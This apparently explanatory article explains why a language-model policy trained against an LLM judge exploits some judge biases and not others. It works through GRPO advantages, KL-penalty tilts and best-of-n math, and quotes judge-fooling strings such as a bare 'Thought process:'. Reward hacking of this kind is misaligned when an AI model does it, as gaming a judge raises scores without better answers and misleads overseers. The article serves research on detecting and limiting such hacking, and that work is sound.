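# Why a trained policy exploits some judge biases and not others: how easily it can produce the favored feature

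## Judges as rewards, and the puzzle of the unused bias

In reinforcement learning from a judge, a language model writes responses to a set of prompts, a second model grades them, and an update makes the well-graded responses more probable. The model being trained is the *policy*, which defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The *starting policy* is the model just before reinforcement learning begins. The grading model is the *judge*, and its grade is the reward. Developers use judges where no program can check a response, as with advice or fiction. They also use them in mathematics, where a correct answer may be written in a form that a simple matching rule rejects.

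Judges make some mistakes systematically, such as giving higher marks to longer answers. A policy trained on those marks can drift toward whatever earns them, so that its reward rises while its answers get no better, or get worse. Researchers call this reward hacking. Training often doesn't exploit the judge's largest flaw first. One explanation is that a flaw matters in training only if the policy can easily produce the kind of response that benefits from it.

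### How a verdict becomes a reward

Some judges grade one response at a time. A common kind is the reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a single response and outputs a score. Developers fit it to pairs of responses in which people have marked the one they prefer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, the Bradley-Terry model. Under this model, the probability that people prefer response A to response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred.

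A prompted language model can do the same job without any fitting. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the judge reads a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, then outputs YES for a reward of 1 or NO for a reward of 0. When there is no reference answer, developers can give the judge a rubric (a written list of criteria) and use the resulting score as the reward.

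Other judges choose between two responses, and developers must convert that choice into a number for each response. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that compares the policy's answer with a fixed "anchor" answer to the same prompt. The judge returns one of five levels, from strongly disfavored to strongly favored, and the developers map these onto a scale from 0 to 1. One of the baselines in *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) instead compares all the policy's responses to a prompt in pairs and rewards each with its share of wins, so a response that beats five of the seven others earns 5/7, or about 0.71.

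### Judge bias, and how an audit measures it

A *judge bias* is a systematic difference in the verdict caused by a feature that does not make the response better. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tests for bias by changing only the surface of an answer, leaving the facts and reasoning alone. An unbiased judge gives both versions the same score on average, so any significant deviation counts as bias. Similarly, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as the sum of the response's true quality, a bias term and noise. Reward hacking then means that the bias term grows while true quality stalls or falls.

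A judge's wrong verdict can come from a lack of competence rather than a bias. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that prefers a response giving the square root of 36 as 7. If the judge fails to notice the wrong arithmetic, it has made an error of competence. It has a bias if it accepts the 7 in more impressive wording but would have rejected it in plain wording.

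Most of their examples use a single question, whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger. A judge with a *length* bias prefers a wordy wrong answer, which opens with a statement about examining the decimal values in detail, to the bare correct one. A judge with a bias toward *confident tone* prefers "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9" to a plain statement of the truth. A judge with a *position* bias compares two responses and favors whichever is in a particular slot. This bias depends on the layout of the comparison rather than on anything in the response, and some developers counter it by judging each pair twice with the order swapped, as in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026).

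The last example is a *stock opening phrase*. Zhao and colleagues found judges that accept the words "Thought process:", with nothing after them, as a correct solution. Stock phrases can also cause a milder problem. Baldo and colleagues point out that starting a reply with "Okay" is harmless unless a model does it in most of its replies. That fault is in the distribution of responses, so nobody could see it by reading a single one.

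A *static audit* measures such biases on a fixed set of responses, with no policy in training. Zhou and colleagues started with pairs of responses that people had ranked. For style biases, they had a language model rewrite each pair so that the worse response gained the feature and the better response lost it, with as little other change as possible. A stronger model checked that the better response was still better. For biases other than length, they also dropped pairs in which the worse response was more than twice as long as the better one, so that length would not affect the measurement. They then calculated the share of pairs that the judge got wrong after the edit, out of those it had originally ranked correctly. With Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, as the judge, this share was 45.8% for position, 41.2% for length and 17.7% for confident tone.

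Audits of judges that accept or reject a single response usually report a *false-positive rate* instead. The auditor submits the same worthless string as the answer to many problems and counts how often the judge accepts it. If a judge accepts "Thought process:" on 60 problems out of 100, its false-positive rate for that string is 60%. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) did this with 13 types of worthless answer on 471 mathematics problems.

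These figures depend on the design of the test as well as on the judge. In an audit of ranked pairs, for example, a feature flips the verdict only when its effect on the judge outweighs the difference in quality between the two responses, so the same bias looks smaller when the quality gaps are wide. However well designed, an audit can't measure how often a given policy would write similar responses, because the auditor chooses or writes the ones being judged.

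### Training against a judge

Suppose a policy gives a plain, correct answer to the question about 0.9 and 0.11 half the time and a long, wrong one the other half. If the judge scores the long answers higher, each round of training moves some probability from the plain answers to the long ones, because the procedure reinforces whatever earned a higher reward, regardless of why the judge gave it.

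Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for this. For each prompt, the policy samples a group of responses and the judge gives each a reward. A response's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's mean reward. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the policy samples eight responses to a hard problem. Seven are honest but wrong attempts, which the judge rejects with a reward of 0, and one consists only of "Thought process:", which the judge accepts with a reward of 1. The mean reward is 0.125, so the empty response has an advantage of 0.875 and each honest attempt has −0.125. Most versions of GRPO then divide by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.35, which raises the empty response's advantage to about 2.5.

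If all eight responses receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. The group also can't directly reinforce a feature that none of its responses shows, however much the judge would have rewarded it.

*Best-of-n* applies the judge without changing the policy. The policy samples n responses, and the system keeps the one the judge scores highest. Suppose 2% of a policy's responses contain some stock phrase, and the judge always scores those above the rest. With n = 10, the chance that at least one response contains the phrase is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, so about 18% of the selected responses have it. With n = 100, about 87% do.

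The change from 2% to 87% is a change in the distribution of responses, and *KL divergence* measures how large such a change is. To compute it, take each response that the new policy may produce, divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the starting policy, take the logarithm, and average over the new policy's responses:

KL(new ‖ start) = Σ p_new(y) · ln( p_new(y) / p_start(y) )

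With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero for a policy that training has not changed. Suppose training raises the share of replies that open with "Okay" from 10% to 50% and changes nothing else about them. The divergence is then 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51 nats. For best-of-n, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists a simple upper bound of ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 3.6 for n = 100.

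The *KL budget* is the amount of divergence a training run uses or is allowed to use. A developer can limit it by stopping early or, with best-of-n, by keeping n small. Another common method is to penalize divergence. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the standard objective as expected reward minus a weight times the KL divergence from a fixed policy. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) gives a version of GRPO with such a term, using the starting policy as the fixed policy. With a weight of 0.1, raising the share of replies with "Okay" from 10% to 50% adds a penalty of 0.051. Because this adds the phrase to another 40% of replies, it improves the objective only if the judge's bonus for the phrase exceeds about 0.13 per reply.

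### The puzzle and the proposed answer

Training often exploits one of a judge's smaller biases and leaves a larger one alone, so a developer can't rely on an audit that ranks biases by size to know what to guard against. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model against a range of judges. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the main runs, and the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of them.

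The proposed answer is that exploitation depends on both the judge's bias and the *reachability* of the feature it favors. A policy exploits a bias only if it already produces the favored feature often enough for training to reward it, or can learn to produce it with a small change from its starting point. Training may therefore amplify a modest bias toward something the policy often writes while leaving unused a large bias toward something it almost never writes.

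In a hypothetical run, the policy generates 256 responses per training step. The judge accepts a lone "{" 90% of the time, but the policy writes one only once in 10,000 responses, so a rewarded "{" turns up about once every 43 steps. The same judge accepts an unsupported claim that the answer is correct only 30% of the time. If the policy makes that claim in 2% of its responses, about 1.5 of them are rewarded in every step. An audit of the judge would rank "{" first by a wide margin, but at the start of training the policy is rewarded for the unsupported claim more than 60 times as often.

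"Reachable" has two easily confused meanings here. It can mean that the policy is able to show the feature in a large share of its responses without much KL divergence, which matters when something limits or penalizes that divergence. It can also mean that the policy produces the feature often enough during training for the judge's rewards to reinforce it. This second meaning applies to any method that trains a policy on its own samples, with or without a divergence penalty.

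The two obstacles usually occur together, because a rare feature is slow to appear and requires a large KL divergence to make common, but either can occur without the other. If a feature appears in one response in a thousand, a run that draws 76,800 responses should contain about 77 examples even if the rate never rises, which may well be enough for reinforcement to begin. Yet bringing the feature to half of all responses requires a KL divergence of about 2.8 nats, and a run limited to one nat could bring it to no more than about 22%. If a feature appears once in a million responses, then even with no KL penalty, the run will most likely end without a single example for the judge to reward, unless training on other things happens to make the feature more common first.

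Evidence for one meaning is therefore not necessarily evidence for the other. Lyu and colleagues trained with GRPO and no KL penalty, so their runs test whether sampling determines which bias a policy exploits, but not whether the KL divergence needed to produce the favored feature does.

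## What a biased feature costs in KL divergence

When training includes a KL penalty, three quantities determine the share of responses that should end up with a feature the judge overrates: the feature's propensity (the share of the starting policy's responses that already show it), the size of the judge's bonus for it, and the weight of the penalty. If the penalty is weak enough, a rare feature with a large bonus can end up in more responses than a common feature with a small one.

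### The best policy under a penalty

Let β be the weight on the KL penalty. For any one prompt, the policy that does best on the penalized objective is

π*(y) = π_start(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward for response y. Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting policy's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. This is an *exponential tilt*. A small β means a weak penalty and a steep tilt. Only the ratio r/β matters, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

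Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty weight. With β as the weight itself, their proof rests on this identity, which holds for any policy π:

E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_start) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The left side is the objective. On the right, only the last term depends on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when π equals π*.

Now take a feature that a response either has or lacks. Let p be its propensity and b the bonus the judge adds for it, and suppose the feature has no other connection with the reward. The tilt then multiplies the total probability of the responses that have the feature by an extra factor of exp(b/β). If q is the feature's share after training,

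q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) · exp(b/β)

The KL penalty never rules a feature out. The same bonus multiplies the odds of a rare feature and a common one by the same factor, but the rare feature starts from much lower odds. At β = 0.1, a feature that starts with a tenth of another's odds needs a bonus 0.23 larger to become equally common.

The same formula follows from looking at how KL divergence grows as the share rises. Raising the share slightly above p adds almost no KL divergence. Each further increase adds more, at a rate equal to the logarithm of the ratio of the current odds to the starting odds. The optimum is where β times that rate equals b.

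### A rare feature against a common one

Suppose the judge gives feature A a bonus of 1, but the starting policy produces A only once in a million responses. Feature B has a bonus of only 0.2, but 30% of responses already show it.

At β = 0.1, the odds of A grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. They rise from one in a million to 0.022, a share of about 2%. The odds of B grow only by a factor of e², about 7.4, but they start at 0.43 and reach 3.2, a share of 76%. Halving β squares both factors. A's odds then rise to 485 to 1 and B's to 23 to 1, so A becomes more common than B.

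| Penalty weight β | Share with A | KL cost of A (nats) | Share with B | KL cost of B (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.015% | 0.0006 | 54% | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.19 | 76% | 0.45 |
| 0.07 | 62% | 7.8 | 88% | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 13.8 | 96% | 1.0 |

A feature reaches half of all responses when its odds equal 1. Setting q to one half in the odds formula and solving for β gives

β = b / ln((1 − p)/p)

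For A this is about 0.072, and for B about 0.24. A overtakes B at a β of about 0.062, where both are in roughly 92% of responses. A goes abruptly from rare to nearly universal while β falls by half.

The KL costs come from the calculation already used for replies that open with "Okay", which in general form is

KL = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

As q approaches 1, the second term vanishes and the first approaches ln(1/p). Producing the feature almost every time therefore requires a KL divergence of about 13.8 nats for A and 1.2 for B. Adding A to every response would raise the average reward by almost 1, or 0.072 per nat. Adding B to every response would raise it by only 0.14, because 30% of responses already receive the bonus, but that is 0.116 per nat. B therefore yields more reward per nat despite its much smaller bonus.

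The comparison matters most when a developer caps the divergence instead of choosing β. If the two features occur independently and their bonuses add, their contributions to the KL divergence add too. A run capped at one nat in total then ends up at the optimum for a β of about 0.092, with B in 79% of responses and A in 5%. A accounts for about half of that nat, even though it appears in only 5% of responses.

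All of this describes the optimum, which a real run may not reach if it never samples A.

### When the feature is not independent of everything else

In practice a biased feature rarely occurs independently of quality. Confident answers may be right more often, for instance, and long ones may cover more of the question. Shapira and colleagues give an exact result that needs no independence. For any bounded property g of a response, with β again as the penalty weight,

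E_π*[g] − E_start[g] = Cov_start(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

The covariance is over responses from the starting policy. The property becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with exp(r/β) among those responses. The result follows from writing the new average of g as the old average of g · exp(r/β), divided by Z, and then subtracting the old average of g.

For a yes-or-no feature the right side becomes

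p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among the starting policy's responses that have the feature, and m₀ is the same average among those that lack it. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and close to zero when the feature is almost always absent or almost always present. Under a strong penalty the whole expression reduces to p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward, divided by β. In that limit, B gains 42,000 times as much share as A.

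The factor p(1 − p) predicts amplification less well when the penalty is weak. At β = 0.05, A has a p(1 − p) of one in a million but still comes to dominate the policy's output, because m₁ is hundreds of millions of times m₀. Shapira and colleagues' remark that a p(1 − p) near zero effectively eliminates amplification holds for moderate reward gaps and strong penalties, but not in general.

An auditor who measures only the average reward gap can even get the direction of the change wrong. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every response with the feature earns 1, while a response without it usually earns 0 and occasionally earns a much larger reward R. Suppose that half of all responses start with the feature, and that 1% of those without it earn R = 3. The average reward is then 1 with the feature and 0.03 without it. At β = 1, the feature's share rises to 70%, but at β = 0.4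 it falls to 39%, because the exponential gives so much weight to the rare responses that earn 3.

Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* that a reward model can have a small average error on the starting policy's responses and still lead to a poor policy, because the tilt amplifies mild errors wherever the reward is high. They assume rewards have an upper limit, so the problem doesn't depend on unbounded scores. Feature A, for example, adds only one millionth of a point to the judge's average error before training, yet it is in nearly every response at β = 0.05.

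### The same calculation for best-of-n

In best-of-n sampling, the number of samples takes the place of the penalty weight. However strong the judge's bias, the share of selected responses with the feature can't exceed the chance that at least one of the n samples has it, which is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For B, this chance is 51% at n = 2 and 97% at n = 10. For A, it is 0.1% at n = 1,000 and doesn't reach 50% until n is about 693,000.

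A larger bonus can't raise this limit, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Once the judge ranks A above everything else, doubling its bonus changes nothing. By contrast, under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, doubling the bonus would take A from 2% of responses to 99.8%. Rarity therefore limits a feature more strictly in best-of-n than in penalized training.

Shapira and colleagues also show that under best-of-n, the average of g changes by n times the covariance between g and Uⁿ⁻¹, where U is the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than the given one. In their experiments on sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), best-of-n moved the rate of agreement in the direction that the average reward gap predicted.

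Researchers often treat the upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n, ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, as its exact value. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the bound can far exceed the true divergence. Suppose a policy has two equally likely outputs and the judge prefers one of them. As n grows, the probability that best-of-n selects the preferred output approaches 1, but the divergence from the original policy never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps rising with n.

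A judge that rewarded only feature B, and broke ties at random, would behave the same way. The divergence would not exceed ln(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats, however many samples the system drew. With long free-form answers and a finely graded judge, the bound can be nearly exact, because the policy is unlikely to write the same response twice in n samples. But any divergence beyond 1.2 nats then comes from selecting for something other than B, so a developer who treats the bound as the divergence caused by the bias will overstate it. For A, the bound at 693,000 samples is 12.4 nats.

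### Judges that only accept or reject

The A and B example gives the two features different bonuses. A judge that gives only 1 or 0 rewards every response it accepts equally, which changes the competition. Dividing the tilt formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_start(y₁)/π_start(y₂) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in image generators, states this as a proposition. If two responses earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and their relative probability doesn't change. So for any one prompt, the optimal policy has the same mix of accepted responses as the starting policy, whatever the value of β.

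Suppose a policy solves a problem in 20% of its attempts and writes only "Thought process:" in 0.1%, and the judge accepts only these two kinds of response. Correct answers outnumber the empty phrase by 200 to 1, so the phrase can never exceed 0.5% of the optimal policy's responses. On a harder problem, which the policy solves once in 100,000 attempts, the phrase is 100 times as common as a correct answer, and with a weak enough KL penalty it would make up about 99% of responses. Whether the optimal policy relies on the phrase therefore depends on how rare the phrase is compared with correct answers.

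Best-of-n has the same limit. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) calculates the accuracy that best-of-n approaches as n grows, for a judge that accepts every correct answer and a fixed share of the wrong ones. If the policy is right 40% of the time and the judge accepts 10% of its wrong answers, accuracy approaches 0.40/(0.40 + 0.06), or 87%. More samples can't improve on that, because the judge can't rank the responses it accepts.

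Actual gradient updates need not keep the mix constant, because one set of parameters controls every response. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, model training without a penalty as a smooth climb in the acceptance rate, and ask when wrong answers become a larger share of the accepted ones. They find two contributions:

- The first is never negative, and it is proportional to the share of accepted responses that are already wrong. A rare exploit gets little help from it.
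- The second can have either sign. It is positive when the same change in parameters that favors correct answers over rejected ones also favors wrong accepted answers over correct ones. This could lift even a rare exploit.

### Rare responses with extreme rewards

The main exception to the argument is that a rare feature dominates once β falls below the crossover value, roughly b/ln(1/p). This value depends on rarity only through a logarithm, so a feature a million times rarer needs only 13.8β more bonus to compensate. If some of the judge's errors are both extremely rare and extremely large, their bonus b can exceed β ln(1/p).

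Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when rewards are *heavy-tailed*, a policy can reach any average reward, however high, with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Rewards are heavy-tailed if the chance of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. One response in a million scores above 100, and those responses average 150. Raising their share to 1% adds about 1.5 to the average reward and about 0.08 nats of KL divergence. Scores above 10,000 occur once in a trillion responses. Raising their share to 0.01% adds the same 1.5 to the average reward but less than 0.002 nats. As the threshold rises further, the KL divergence needed for the same gain approaches zero. If the extreme scores are errors, the policy gains this reward without giving better answers. Kwa and colleagues call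 this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

When rewards are light-tailed, a limited KL divergence allows only a limited gain. Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if the judge's error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit. They doubt that the independence holds in practice, because earlier experiments found that quality fell when policies moved too far.

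When they checked real reward models, the rewards looked light-tailed. They had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 short responses and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The scores were close to a normal distribution. Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched directly for token sequences with high rewards. The best one they found scored about 2.2, against an average of 0.3, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that used it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise its average reward by only about 0.02. By the crossover formula, β would have to fall to about 0.0014 before the policy produced mostly that sequence. They acknowledge that a stronger search might find a sequence that raises reward with less KL divergence.

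The exception can't arise in its full form when a judge's rewards lie between 0 and 1, because no bonus can exceed 1. A feature with a propensity of one in a million will therefore appear in fewer than half of all responses unless β is under 0.072.

### What training runs with a penalty have tested

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares two policies trained on an ordinary reward model, one with a KL penalty and one without. The penalized policy performed much better. This supports the general idea that penalizing divergence limits exploitation, but the comparison covers only two settings and doesn't identify which biases the penalty held back.

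Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the exception in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO against a small reward model and tracked quality with a stronger reward model not used in training. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign, which preserves the judge's ranking but makes extreme scores far larger. With a KL penalty, the training reward generally kept rising, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed.

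They then replaced KL with *Rényi divergence*, a family of measures that penalizes large increases in the probability of rare responses more heavily. KL divergence averages the logarithms of the probability ratios, while Rényi divergence of order 2 takes the logarithm of the average ratio, so a few huge ratios can dominate it. In the example at β = 0.1, B's rise to 76% gives a KL divergence of 0.45 nats and an order-2 Rényi divergence of 0.70. A's rise to 2% gives only 0.19 nats in KL but 6.1 in Rényi. In the experiments, the stronger model's score usually rose and leveled off under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. The same contrast appeared when the policy learned to exploit a reward model with meaningless strings of tokens, with the rewards left unaltered.

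Some of that stability may come from a stronger penalty, because Zhang and colleagues kept the penalty weight at 1 throughout and Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence. Similarly, raising rewards to the 8th power makes the largest scores far larger than a fixed penalty, which mixes the effect of heavy tails with that of a weaker constraint.

Neither experiment varies β while a rare feature and a common one compete, so the reversal between A and B follows from the formula but remains untested. A direct test would train the same policy at several values of β, with a large bonus on a rare phrase and a small one on a common habit, and check whether the phrase overtakes the habit near the predicted β. The phrase would have to be common enough to be sampled during training.

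Even a well-chosen β can't separate exploits from good answers, because the KL penalty for making a response common depends only on how rare it was. The penalty is the same for a correct proof that the policy writes once in a million attempts as for an equally rare empty phrase. Moya and colleagues prove a general version of this for judges that accept or reject. If the correct responses and the errors among those accepted were swapped, the judge's verdicts and the whole training record would stay the same, so any update that reduced the errors in the first case would reduce the correct answers in the second. A method that uses only the policy and the judge's verdicts, as a KL penalty does, therefore can't guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses.

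## How sampled training finds a feature, and how to estimate its rate beforehand

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty covers every response the starting policy could write, including one it would write once in a billion attempts, but a training run uses only the responses it samples. A feature that appears in most of the best policy's responses may therefore never appear in the trained policy's.

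*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a language model could write from what a limited number of samples will contain. The model gives every possible next token a probability above zero, so no text is impossible, but many responses are too improbable to appear in any realistic number of samples. If a feature has propensity p, the chance that n independent samples all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ.

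A run of 300 steps with 256 responses each produces 76,800 responses. A feature with a propensity of one in a million has about a 93% chance of never appearing among them, while one with a propensity of one in 10,000 should appear about eight times.

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves a related limit for a simplified class of models. If a method can only sample from the starting model, that model's poor coverage of good responses sets a minimum on the method's running time, no matter how it explores.

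### Where a rare feature drops out of a GRPO step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO. In each step, the policy samples a group of responses to each prompt and the judge rewards each response. The software then subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and updates the policy. Lyu and colleagues sampled 8 responses to each of 32 prompts, or 256 per step. Hugging Face's open implementation, documented in *GRPO Trainer*, sets the weight of the KL penalty to zero by default, so in many runs only sampling and the reward determine which features spread.

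Training usually misses a rare feature because none of the sampled responses contain it, and the later steps use only those responses. Subtracting the mean reward can also remove the signal for a feature that was sampled. If every response in a group has the same reward, the subtraction leaves them all at zero, and the policy learns nothing from that group.

Most groups that do teach the policy something will still miss a rare feature. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often this happens for rare correct answers, and the same formula works for rare exploits. Let q be the share of all responses that the judge accepts, and r the share that show the feature and win acceptance. In a group of G responses, the chance of mixed rewards with no rewarded example of the feature is

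(1 − r)ᴳ − (q − r)ᴳ − (1 − q)ᴳ

With q = 0.2, r = 0.001 and G = 8, this is 82%. In another 17% of groups the judge rejects everything, and fewer than 1% contain a rewarded example.

A feature that doesn't appear in a sampled group can also lose probability. Probabilities sum to 1, so raising the probability of the sampled successes lowers the total for everything else. Plyusov and colleagues simulated a policy choosing among 128,000 actions, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of correct actions rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated in a small subset while the other correct actions lost probability. They caution that the specific group sizes don't carry over to language models.

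Two papers on language models describe a similar tendency for training to favor what is already common. According to *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), when two responses both earn the reward, the updates favor the one that was more likely at the start. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) finds that when an update penalizes a token, the freed probability goes disproportionately to alternatives that were already likely.

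Results on correct answers suggest that training mostly reuses what the starting policy already samples. Wu and colleagues compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model with its trained version, ProRL-1.5B-v2, often drawing thousands of responses per question. Both versions solved 2,388 questions at least once. Another 48 were solved only by the trained version, and another 175 only by the original. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) examines steps in derivations that succeeded only after training. In a small random sample of these steps, a human reader confirmed ten as new, but nine of the ten also appeared in samples from the model before training.

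A feature's absence from a handful of samples is weak evidence that training will never find it. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) follows 3,795 problems on which a model failed all eight of its initial attempts. During training, the model solved about 65% of them at least once. Eight failures on a problem show only, with 95% confidence, that the model's success rate on it was below 31%, so the model may have been able to solve many of these problems occasionally before training. Training on other problems may also have made some of them easier.

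### Exposure: how many rewarded examples to expect

Suppose a step draws N responses. Each has a probability p of showing the feature, and the judge accepts a wrong response that shows it with probability FPR. The expected number of rewarded exploits per step is then

exposure = N · p · FPR

With N = 256, p = 0.01 and an FPR of 0.6, the exposure is about 1.5. The first rewarded example takes 1/exposure steps on average, so an exposure of 0.01 means a wait of about 100 steps. These figures describe the start of training, because p rises and rewards come faster once the updates begin to reinforce the feature.

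A policy can produce very few exploits before training. Lyu and colleagues found that only 19 of 174,760 responses from their untrained policy used any of 14 known types of exploit. A judge that accepted all of these would reward fewer than 0.03 responses per step on average, or about eight in a whole run. When they trained that policy, one run produced five such responses in 76,800, and the policy didn't learn any exploit. By comparison, a judge they built to accept every answer without a box around it gave about 300 undeserved rewards before the policy began exploiting it.

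Multiplying a feature's average propensity by the judge's average false positive rate can misestimate how often exploits are rewarded when both quantities vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose a feature appears in 2% of responses to half of the prompts, where the judge accepts it 80% of the time, and never appears on the other half, where the judge would always reject it. The rate of rewarded exploits is 0.8%. The average propensity is 1% and the average false positive rate is 40%, so their product is 0.4%, half the true value.

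The FPR should also be measured on the exact strings the policy tends to write, because Lyu and colleagues found that a single string's FPR could differ from its family's average by as much as 67 percentage points.

### What each reward is worth

Exposure counts rewards, but a reward moves the policy further in some groups than in others. Let q now be the share of accepted responses within one group. With rewards of 1 and 0, the group's mean is q, so an accepted response lies 1 − q above it. The standard deviation of such rewards is √(q(1 − q)). As *SPPO* (2026) sets out, the usual estimate from a sample of G multiplies the variance by G/(G − 1). For a group of eight, the advantage of an accepted response is therefore

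(1 − q) / √((8/7) · q(1 − q)) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q))

An accepted response has an advantage of about 1.9 at q = 0.2 and about 0.7 at q = 0.64. These values of q are roughly the acceptance rates that Lyu and colleagues saw on hard and easy problems, so the same accepted exploit counts for about 2.7 times as much on the hard ones. A rejected response has an advantage of −√(7q/(8(1 − q))), which is −0.5 at q = 0.2 and −1.2 at q = 0.64. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) interprets this as a reweighting in which GRPO strongly reinforces rare successes and strongly penalizes rare failures.

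Most of the difference comes from subtracting the mean. Without the division, which Hugging Face makes optional, an accepted response would have an advantage of 0.8 in the first case and 0.36 in the second, a ratio of 2.2.

The formula assumes that every group has exactly the average acceptance rate, but a group of eight can't have exactly 20% of its responses accepted. If the judge accepts each of the other seven responses independently with probability q, the average advantage of an accepted exploit is about 1.6 at q = 0.2 and 0.64 at q = 0.64. The ratio of these advantages is about 2.5, only slightly lower than the formula gives.

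Whether the feature spreads also depends on the times the judge rejects it. Write s for the group's standard deviation. A sampled response with the feature has an advantage of (1 − q)/s with probability FPR, and −q/s otherwise. Its average advantage is

FPR · (1 − q)/s − (1 − FPR) · q/s = (FPR − q)/s

This is positive only if the judge accepts the feature more often than it accepts the group's responses overall. An exploit with a false positive rate of 60% gains on prompts where the judge accepts 20% of responses. It loses slightly on easier prompts, where the judge accepts 64% and the policy does better by answering the question.

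Lyu and colleagues multiply this average by the propensity to get an *expected-advantage score*:

p · (FPR − q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀))

Here q₀ is the share of the starting policy's responses that the judge accepts. The score leaves out the factor √(7/8), which is the same for every feature. If two features are equally common but one has an FPR of 60% and the other 30%, the first has twice the exposure of the second. At q₀ = 0.2, its expected-advantage score is four times as high, because its FPR is 40 percentage points above q₀ and the other's is only 10 points above. At q₀ = 0.64, both scores are negative, but the exposures are unchanged.

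As the policy learns to answer correctly, or to use another exploit, the judge accepts more of the responses in each group. This raises the acceptance rate a feature needs to be reinforced, so a feature with a modest FPR can go from becoming more common to becoming less common. The averages also leave out the effects of shared parameters.

### Estimating propensity from samples and likelihoods

The simplest way to estimate propensity is to sample the starting policy and count how often the feature appears. The prompts and sampling settings should match those of the planned run. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much both matter for harmful answers. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at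 least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Harmless changes to the wording of a request could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

Lyu and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 250 problems, 4,000 in total, which is about 5% of what a training run uses. A feature that appears in 30 of these responses has an estimated propensity of 0.75%, with a standard error of about a fifth of that estimate.

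If the feature never appears, the sample still gives an upper limit. The largest propensity u that would produce n misses with a probability of at least 5% satisfies (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

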